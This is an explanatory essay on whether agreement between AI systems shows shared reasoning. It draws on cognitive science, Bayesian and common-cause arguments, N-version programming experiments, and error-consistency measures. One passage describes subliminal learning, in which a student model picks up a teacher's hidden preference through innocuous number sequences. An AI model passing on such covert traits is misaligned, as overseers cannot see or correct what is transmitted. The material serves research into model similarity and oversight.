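# Does agreement between AI systems show that they reason alike?

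## What would count as two AI systems reasoning the same way?

Different artificial intelligence (AI) systems often give the same answer to the same question. Chatbots from rival companies will name the same capital city or suggest the same repair for a faulty program, and sometimes they make the same mistake. Whether the systems also reason alike matters in practice. If they do, research on one is informative about the other, and a user who checks one against the other gets a less independent second opinion than it seems. "Reasoning the same way" can mean at least four things, and a case much simpler than a chatbot shows how they differ.

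Three short programs each take a whole number n and return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first adds the numbers in turn. The second uses the formula n(n+1)/2. The third looks up the answer in a table prepared in advance for every n up to 1,000. For n = 100, all three return 5050.

| | Adding in turn | Formula | Stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values between input and output, n = 100 | 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 4950 | 101, then 10,100 | none |
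| Cost | about n additions | one addition, one multiplication, one halving | one look-up, plus memory for 1,000 answers |
| Output for n = 1,001 | 501,501 | 501,501 | no answer |

In the weakest sense, two systems reason the same way if they give the same answer to one question. The three programs do so at n = 100, but so does a program that ignores its input and always prints 5050. Agreement is always on particular inputs, so a report of agreement means little unless it specifies them.

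A stronger claim is that two systems share an input-output function, meaning that they give the same output for every possible input, whatever steps they use. Adding in turn and the formula share one for all positive whole numbers. The table matches them only up to 1,000, and a tester who never tried a larger number would not discover the difference.

A shared algorithm is a stronger similarity still, meaning that both systems go through the same sequence of steps and intermediate quantities from input to output. The three programs use different algorithms, as the first row of the table shows. Finally, two systems might share a mechanism, which is the physical or numerical parts that carry out the algorithm and how those parts interact. A laptop and a person with an abacus can use the same algorithm, adding numbers one after another, with no parts in common.

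### Levels, equivalence and a very large table

Cognitive scientists met this problem decades ago, when they began to write programs that imitated people. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires three levels of explanation, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles of goods separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item refunds its price. Only addition satisfies all these rules. The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to combine them, such as adding decimal digits from the right and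 carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. The same algorithm can run on different hardware, such as a child with a pencil or the register's wires and transistors.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Different algorithms can perform the same task, and the same algorithm can run on very different devices. One of his examples is a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe using the standard algorithm. In his terms, the adding program and the formula perform the same task (the top level) with different algorithms (the middle level).

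The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn named the two kinds of match. Systems are weakly equivalent when they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm and the same set of basic operations, which he called the functional architecture. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), he pointed out that computers routinely do sums in binary with special-purpose operations, quite unlike the way children learn to do them at school, so a program that gives the same answers as a pupil may explain nothing about the pupil.

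The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines the stricter notion precisely. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and if, on any system able to run both, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one intermediate state of the other, with the same transitions between them. In an example he takes from Owen Flanagan, a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and an observer might well guess that it repeats its input. But for 6 it returns 126, because its rule is (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the long product is zero for the first five inputs. A second program that adds (2n − n) instead of n would give the same output for every input but compute different intermediate values. Flanagan was willing to accept both rules as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that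 they are incompatible hypotheses about its intermediate states, so at most one of them is true, and comparing outputs cannot show which.

Other kinds of evidence, such as timing, might distinguish between algorithms. Pylyshyn noticed that a calculator can take longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, while adding both equally fast, and that an unusually quick logarithm of 1 would suggest a stored answer. Timing would likewise distinguish the program that adds the numbers one at a time from the other two sum programs. Buller doubts that timing is enough by itself. He argues that it discriminates between algorithms only if each computational state corresponds to a regular kind of physical state, and concludes that research on mental procedures must proceed together with brain research.

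A related thesis in philosophy is that one psychological kind, such as pain, can have many physical realizations. Hilary Putnam observed in 1967 that humans, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly, and that a silicon robot might feel it too. If so, pain cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state. Jerry Fodor extended the point in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics, arguing that their categories will not match those of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the long debate that followed.

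In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that converses for an hour using only a stored table. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. Programmers go through them all and record those that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the interrogator replies, it searches for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can answer anything sensibly for the full hour. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer had thought of every clever remark it made. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on the processing behind it. He answered the objection about the time limit by saying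 that a larger table would cover any longer test.

Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block himself thought that a system could be intelligent even if its processing was unfamiliar, so two systems can both reason but do so differently. He imagined Martians who behave like humans but work on quite different internal principles, and thought it chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent.

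Block's machine could not be built in practice. If the interrogator had just two options at each of a thousand words, the table would need about 10^301 entries, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. The example still refutes the idea that matching behaviour guarantees matching processes, because for that the machine only has to be possible in principle. But it gives no reason to think that any system in use holds a conversation by pure look-up, and agreement over a wide enough range of inputs is evidence against that.

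### The level of description

Suppose a fourth sum program adds the numbers from the top down, so that its running totals are 100, 199, 297 and so on. It performs the same kind of operation about the same number of times as a program that adds from 1 upwards, but its running totals are different. Whether the two programs use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we decide must match.

The loosest standard treats two programs as the same if they compute the same function. Every correct program for a task then matches every other. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives a case where this is plainly wrong, comparing an efficient method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that links a set of points with a brute-force search through all the candidates. The strictest standard treats two programs as the same only if their text is identical, so adding a comment creates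 a new algorithm. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2006), groups programs that are "essentially the same" and calls each group an algorithm, but he grants that where to draw the boundaries is subjective. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion of sameness, partly because reasonable people disagree about particular pairs.

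Pylyshyn's version of the difficulty, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), concerned which operations to treat as basic. In the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, he draws on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem solving to explain that too coarse a description hides the real problem solving inside a single "step", while too fine a description makes each step look arbitrary, because the plan that explains it lies at a higher level. The choice can change whether two programs count as reasoning the same way. When the formula program runs on a machine with a built-in multiplier, 100 × 101 is one step. On a machine that can only add, the multiplication is a long run of additions, and the program looks more like its rival.

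Philosophers have used the same point against multiple realizability. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that its defenders describe mental states broadly enough that a human and an octopus share them, but describe brain states in so much detail that the two differ. If both kinds of state are described at the same level of detail, they argued, the mismatch disappears. Lawrence Shapiro added that a physical difference matters only if it affects how a thing does its job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but not in anything that affects how they pull corks, so they are not two ways of being a corkscrew. The level of detail for comparing AI systems should likewise depend on the purpose of the comparison, and should be chosen before looking at the results, because a free choice afterwards can produce either verdict. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*,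 Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explicitly choose their level by purpose. They judge Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers, and instead compare them on seven broad features of a process, such as trial and revision.

Recent attempts to measure the similarity of algorithms mostly treat sameness as a matter of degree. The 2025 paper *When are two algorithms the same?* defines a distance between programs that compute the same function, based on chains of rewriting steps that preserve the function. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, start from four standards in order of increasing strictness: the same outputs, the same compiled instructions, the same syntactic structure and the same text. One of their examples compares a program that searches for whole numbers satisfying 2^n − 7 = x² and returns the largest x it finds,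 which is 181, with a program that just returns 181. The two programs always produce the same output but have different compiled instructions.

Sohail and Ali then fix the level at Python programs and describe each program by a list of measurements: whether its outputs on chosen inputs agree with another's, how its memory use and running time grow with input size, and which basic operations it uses. They collected 350 programs for sorting lists, searching lists and testing for prime numbers, and used a standard clustering method to group the sorting programs by these measurements alone. The groups matched the programmer's intended algorithm 79.1% of the time. This is useful for spotting near-duplicates, but the measurements do not include intermediate values. They would easily separate the three sum programs, since one adds, one also multiplies and one does no arithmetic. They would probably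 group adding upwards with adding downwards, which is right for most purposes but wrong for a study of intermediate values.

### What there is to compare inside a language model

Anyone can read the code of the sum programs, but no one can read a language model's algorithm this way, because its developers do not write it. A language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors by arithmetic with the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces at some point in the stack.

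*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It was a direction in the model's activity that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, even when asked about the most fattening food at McDonald's. Changing an internal quantity and observing the output is called an intervention, and this one shows that the network uses the representation. A circuit is a larger unit, a subset of the network's components that together produce a given behaviour.

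Two separately trained models have no neurons in common, so saying they share a mechanism means that their parts correspond and interact in the same way. Saying they share an algorithm is a weaker claim, requiring only that the intermediate quantities and the steps between them correspond at the chosen level of description. Causal abstraction is one formal method for testing such correspondences, by intervening on the models. Small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face can give identical answers using different methods.

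Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn about comparisons between models and people that reproducing a pattern of behaviour does not by itself identify the mechanism behind it. The warning holds between two models as well, so the inference from agreement to shared reasoning cannot be a proof. It can still be a matter of probability. By Bayes' rule,

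odds of a shared algorithm after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement if the algorithm is shared) / P(agreement if it is not).

For the sum programs at n = 100 the fraction is 1, because every correct method returns 5050, and the agreement is worth nothing. It is worth more where systems with different algorithms would have been likely to disagree. Set out in full, the inference runs:

1. Systems A and B give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs.
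2. Systems with different algorithms would be unlikely to agree that much on those inputs, while systems with the same algorithm would be likely to.
3. A shared algorithm was not very improbable to begin with.
4. Therefore A and B probably use the same algorithm, at a stated level of description.

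## Why might different AI systems give the same answer?

The second step of that argument needs the most support, because systems with different algorithms can have other reasons to agree. Suppose a user asks two chatbots from rival companies for the capital of Australia, and both reply "Canberra". There are at least five possible explanations:

- Canberra is the capital, and each system found the right answer in its own way.
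- The question steers any system towards that reply, as "It's Canberra, isn't it?" would.
- Both systems learned from the same text, in which "Canberra" and "the capital of Australia" often occur together.
- One company trained its system on the other system's answers.
- Both systems use the same algorithm to get from a country to its capital.

Several of these explanations may be true at once. For example, training on the same text might give two systems the same algorithm, or different algorithms that reproduce the same sentence.

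### Common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a general rule about such coincidences in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out as follows. Suppose that events A and B happen together more often than they would if they were unrelated, so that

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B).

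If two events A and B are correlated, then A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C "screens off" A from B, meaning that once we know whether C happened, learning that A happened gives us no further information about B.

In Reichenbach's own example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company sometimes fall ill, and they usually eat at the same restaurants. With the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor then has an 80% chance of falling ill, compared with 10% on other nights. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The food accounts for the whole correlation, because among the nights with bad food, the lady is no more likely to be ill when the man is ill, and the same is true among the other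 nights.

Training one AI system on another's answers is a case of A causing B. The truth, the wording of the question and shared training text are common causes. A shared algorithm fits the scheme less neatly, because it is a similarity between the systems that itself needs a cause, such as similar training. So the principle supports inferring some causal connection from correlated answers, but we can't use it to determine whether that connection gave the systems the same algorithm.

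Comparing two systems' mistakes can show whether something besides the truth connects their answers. If the truth were the only connection, then among questions with the same correct answer, knowing that one system was wrong would not help predict the other's answer. If it does help, something else connects them, perhaps the difficulty of certain questions, a false statement in both sets of training text, or a shared algorithm.

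The principle concerns frequencies, so a single coincidence doesn't prove a common cause. If both actors are ill one night, the probability that the food was bad is about 88%. Correlations in a sample can also mislead. The encyclopedia cites Elliott Sober's observation that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries. Years with higher seas therefore tend to have more expensive bread, though neither affects the other and nothing obvious drives both. Test scores of two companies' models would likewise correlate over the years if both companies were improving their models. Comparing many answers collected at one time avoids this problem.

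### How much is an agreement worth?

The fraction in Bayes' rule at the end of the previous section is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence from an agreement is. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose two systems with the same algorithm agree on 98% of questions, falling short of 100% because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose two systems with different algorithms are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Both will be right on about 90% of questions (0.95 × 0.95), and they will hardly ever agree on a wrong answer, so they will agree about 90% of the time. A single agreement is therefore about 1.09 times as likely if the systems share an algorithm as if they don't (a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90). Seeing one agreement should raise a 20% probability that they share an algorithm to about 21%.

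These small ratios multiply, though, if the questions are independent. A hundred agreements in a row have a ratio of (0.98/0.90)^100, or about 5,000, so the same person should be nearly certain that the systems share an algorithm. Each disagreement has a ratio of 0.02/0.10, which divides the odds of a shared algorithm by five. With 95 agreements and 5 disagreements, the evidence is almost exactly neutral, and with 90 and 10 it favours different algorithms by about 4,600 to 1. A high rate of agreement can therefore be evidence against a shared algorithm, if systems that shared one would have agreed even more.

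The ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the questions are independent. A hundred questions about capital cities may test much the same thing a hundred times. If the questions fall into ten groups, and agreement on one question in a group guarantees agreement on the other nine, then only ten agreements count and the ratio drops from 5,000 to about 2.3.

A bigger problem is that the figure of 5,000 assumes a rival hypothesis under which the systems would sometimes disagree. If the rival hypothesis is instead that they use different algorithms to compute the same input-output function, the probability of agreement is 98% under both hypotheses. The ratio is then 1, and further agreements don't change it. No number of matching sums would distinguish the program that adds the numbers in turn from the one that uses the formula.

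Suppose we start with a 20% probability that the systems share an algorithm, a 20% probability that they use different algorithms for the same function, and a 60% probability that they use different algorithms with unrelated mistakes. A hundred matching answers would almost rule out the third possibility. The first two would remain equally likely, so the probability of a shared algorithm would rise to about 50%, and further matches would not raise it beyond that.

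Shared mistakes can be more informative than shared correct answers, since there is usually one way to be right and many ways to be wrong, but they are less informative when one wrong answer is especially tempting. Suppose two systems both get a multiple-choice question wrong, and it has nine wrong options. Suppose also that systems with the same algorithm choose the same wrong option 98% of the time. If systems with different algorithms are equally likely to choose each wrong option, they match one time in nine, so a match is about 8.8 times as likely when the algorithm is shared. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Many people, for example, think the capital of Australia is Sydney. If one option attracts 80% of all errors and the other eight share the rest equally, two unrelated systems match with probability 0.8² + 8 × 0.025², or 0.645, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

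| Observation | Probability if the algorithm is the same | Probability if it is different | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matching answer | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 100 independent matching answers | 0.13 | 0.000027 | about 5,000 |
| One matching answer, when the rival computes the same function | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Same wrong answer, errors spread evenly over nine options | 0.98 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| Same wrong answer, one option attracts 80% of errors | 0.98 | 0.645 | 1.5 |

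A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two systems that are both wrong must agree, and their agreement adds no information beyond the fact that both are wrong. The fact that both got the same question wrong may still be informative, depending on how often unrelated systems do so, which software engineers measured in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same job without talking to one another. The programs all run on the same inputs, and the majority answer is used. Most of the method's expected reliability depends on the assumption that programs developed independently will also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

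Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections, check fifteen conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, but they could consult any books. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from California. They ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the 241 true-or-false results it gave for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

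Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, which is just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. Knight and Leveson compared this with a null model, a statistical description of what would happen if nothing connected the failures. If program i fails with probability pᵢ on every input, independently of the others, then

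P(no failures) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

A similar calculation gives the probability of exactly one failure, and the remainder is the probability of two or more. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, puts the expected number of joint failures at about 127, a tenth of the number found in the experiment. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

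As far as anyone knows, the students had not copied from one another, and joint failures were not confined to programs from one university, which points to common causes. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused the failures, since they had revised it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and the shared faults they examined were subtle errors of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Although the algorithms in two of the programs shared this mistake, they otherwise differed, so it made one program fail on 231 inputs and the other on only 37. The first program failed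 every time the second did.

The later analysis of the faults matters more for judging whether agreement shows similar reasoning. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the code. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In others, apparently different logical errors caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the solution. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, add that some of these faults were in completely unrelated parts of the programs. This puzzled them until they examined each program's intermediate computations for those inputs. For example, a program that handles angles imprecisely and one that omits the 180-degree case could both fail when three points lie almost in a line.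 *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a separate study of 20 programs, also reports that conceptually unrelated errors can cause coincident failures.

Differences in difficulty between inputs can make programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programs share no method. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on its own random half of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given programs would fail together on 0.0025% of them, but they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. Difficulty explains all of this excess, because among the hard inputs, one program's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

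Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, objected that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that no experiment had shown this, and that a NASA-led study with 20 programs from four universities had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Mark Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the programs gave the same wrong output. They replied that a system can't keep running when most of its programs fail, even if the failures differ. Joseph's objection still matters for the question here, because the 1,255 cases are inputs on which more than one program was wrong, and those programs didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

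*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between differences in how people develop programs, differences between the programs themselves, and differences in when the programs fail. Developing programs in different ways is supposed to produce different code, and different code is supposed to fail at different times. Neither step is guaranteed, so we can't infer from similar failures that the programs are alike inside.

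### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write and test software. They used the original specification and combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these programs, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

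Programs written by different companies' agents still often failed on the same inputs. Among the 158 pairs in which different agent systems wrote the two programs and both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The figure for pairs from the same agent system was not much higher, at 34 out of 52 (65%).

This time most of the overlap came from one mistake. Two of the conditions involve finding the smallest circle that contains three points, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three instead. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is big enough, but the circle through all three has radius 13. A program with this fault will wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Ron and colleagues could confirm by reading the code that the identical failures came from the same wrong step.

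Their other findings give less support to the inference. The specification left open whether to measure an angle directly or calculate it from the angle on the other side. The two methods always give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires comparisons with a rounding tolerance, so the answers can differ near the threshold. Programs using different methods would agree on almost every input, which would hide the difference between them. The programs' shared circle mistake also doesn't show that the models that wrote them reasoned alike, since the same shortcut might have appeared in each model's training text. Ron and colleagues list shared training text and overlapping model ancestry among the factors they could not separate.

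Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced failures. Across every possible set of three, the average was 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Researchers have since measured correlated errors directly in language models' answers.

### Agreement where there is no right answer

If a question has no correct answer, AI systems can't be giving the same answer because it is correct. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), studied how language models respond to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the replies fell into two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They took this and similar results as a sign that models are converging on a narrow range of ideas.

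Researchers measured similarity by turning each reply into a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between pairs of vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. For replies to the same request, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Pairs of replies to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

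*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is too easy, because any two replies to the same request, from people or from machines, will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. It proposes comparing pairs of replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the apparent similarity comes from the question.

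They also had a language model label what each reply compared time to. Of the replies from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a new sample from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. Systems from different companies therefore agreed very strongly, with one dominant answer and many rare alternatives. But comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and nobody has collected a reliable sample of human replies for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. If most people would also write about a river, the models may only be reproducing a common habit of human writing, and any algorithm that learned the habit would give the same answer.

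*Artificial Hivemind* also compares models more directly. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 replies from 25 models and found that the 50 most alike came from about 8 models. If different models' replies never overlapped, those 50 would all come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote a reply. The figure of 8 is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for 25 writers known to think differently.

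The wording of the request also strongly affects the answers. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the replies that Schaeffer and colleagues could classify. When they asked for something less predictable, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, that idea's share fell to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and more of the replies could not be classified. At least part of the agreement therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as on the model.

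*Shared Imagination* (2024) uses questions about things that don't exist. One language model invents a concept, writes a multiple-choice question about it and marks one of four options as correct. A second model, which sees the options in a different order, then tries to answer. Across 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, the answers matched the marked option 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

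Knowledge and memorisation can't explain the agreement, because there was no fact to know and no text about the concept to memorise. But the wording of a question can still suggest an answer. If a question asked about the made-up "Harlow cooling theorem" and only one option mentioned temperature, a person would probably choose that option too. Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline, for the same reason that replies to unrelated requests were. A better one would be the score of people, or of systems known to work differently, on the same questions. Similar training is still a plausible cause of some of the excess agreement, since models trained on the same textbooks might have learned similar patterns for what a textbook answer sounds like. Several different algorithms could produce that shared tendency.

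### When one system learns from another

Distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is the clearest case of one system's answers causing another's. It makes agreement likely whether or not the student works like the teacher. Suppose a student with a different algorithm agrees with its teacher on 97% of questions, again an invented figure. The likelihood ratio for one agreement is then 0.98/0.97, and a hundred agreements multiply the odds by about 2.8 instead of 5,000. Anyone using two models' agreement as evidence about their reasoning should first find out whether one learned from the other.

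A student can copy its teacher's answers without copying its method, because training on answers doesn't directly reward any particular way of reaching them. A student trained only on the formula program's answers for n up to 1,000 could match every one by adding the numbers in turn or by storing a table. A student too small to store the table would have to learn some rule, but it could be a different rule from the teacher's. Training on the teacher's written reasoning also supplies some intermediate steps, though a model's written steps aren't necessarily the ones that produce its answer.

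Distillation can also pass on more than the training data appears to contain, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that they prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Although the numbers contained no reference to cats, a student trained on them sometimes acquired the obsession and answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

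The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, the trained network that developers adapt for particular uses. This suggests that the numbers transmit the preference through network details that the two models already share, rather than through any meaning a reader could find in them. The effect may be even narrower, since the 2026 paper, as its title indicates, attributes it to LoRA, a method of adapting a model by training a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed.

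Two models adapted from the same base begin with identical weights, so they are likely to share a mechanism even before anyone compares their answers. Most of the evidence for that mechanism comes from their shared history. If both models show a preference for cats, searching the training data for mentions of cats would not reveal whether one learned the preference from the other.

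## Does making the same mistakes show a shared mechanism?

In the N-version experiments, researchers could read the code to find out why two programs had failed on the same input. Nobody can read a language model that way, and many companies keep their models' weights secret. Answers to test questions are much easier to obtain, so researchers often study shared mistakes as a substitute for looking inside the models.

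The reasoning for treating shared mistakes as evidence of a shared mechanism comes from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), in which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare image-recognition networks with people. They argue that if two systems use the same strategy, by which they mean an algorithm, they should find the same images difficult and get the same ones wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, treating mistakes as a proxy for internal mechanisms.

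Similar mistakes may come from different mechanisms, even if similar mechanisms always produce similar mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always give the same output. The example extends to mistakes. If both programs compare numbers as text, so that 10 comes before 9, they will produce identical wrong lists by different methods. The mistake shows that the programs share a faulty comparison, but not that they share a sorting algorithm.

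Systems can also share a mechanism without making the same mistakes. Two programs that look up answers in stored tables use the same algorithm, but if their tables contain different misprints, they make unrelated mistakes. We could count the table's contents as part of the algorithm, in which case the algorithms differ. But a language model stores its facts and its methods in the same weights, so it is hard to separate its algorithm from the information it uses.

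### Error consistency

Two accurate systems will be right together on most items whether or not they have anything in common, so any measure of shared mistakes has to allow for accuracy. Suppose two independent systems are each right on 90% of items. Both are right on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they are right or wrong together on 82%. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected overlap is

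c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency compares this with c_obs, the share of items on which the systems really were right or wrong together:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The top of the fraction is the overlap beyond chance, and the bottom is the largest value the top could have. A κ of 0 means the overlap is what chance would produce, and 1 means the systems are always right and wrong on the same items. If the two systems at 90% were right or wrong together on 91% of items, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They would both be wrong on 5.5% of items, instead of the 1% expected by chance.

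Geirhos and colleagues used this measure to compare people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image-recognition network. On 160 line drawings, the highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and different patterns of connections. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that the networks use fairly similar strategies and that people use a very different one.

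The second conclusion has better support than the first. All the networks learned from the same collection of images, which could give them the same weaknesses. Another network, CORnet-S, imitates the brain's visual system by passing signals repeatedly through the same layers, whereas signals go through ResNet-50 once. Even so, κ between the two was 0.711. Perhaps the repetition hardly affects how CORnet-S recognises objects, or perhaps networks can compute differently and still make the same mistakes. We can't tell which from error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues found it puzzling that all the designs they tested behaved so much alike, when networks of one design trained from different random starting points often differ internally.

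They also infer too much when they interpret any κ above zero as a sign of similar strategies. The previous section described hypothetical programs with no method in common, each failing on its own random half of the hardest 1% of inputs. Two such programs have a κ of about 0.5, well above the κ for two people looking at the same pictures.

### Counting which mistake

If one chatbot gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and another gives Melbourne, error consistency counts this as a match, because both are wrong. It also doesn't measure confidence. A model that gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49% is almost the same as one that gives them 49% and 51%, but their top answers differ.

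Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix both problems. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option and add up the results for all the options. This is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement:

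c_obs = average of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option).

For the chance level, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let k be the number of options in a question. Then

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

and CAPA is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), as before. For two models at 90% on four-option questions, the chance level is now 81.3% instead of 82%, because two wrong answers match by luck only a third of the time.

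That last step assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, so one tempting wrong option is enough to raise CAPA. CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. On two-option questions, a model that always gave 50% to each option would score 0 against an exact copy of itself.

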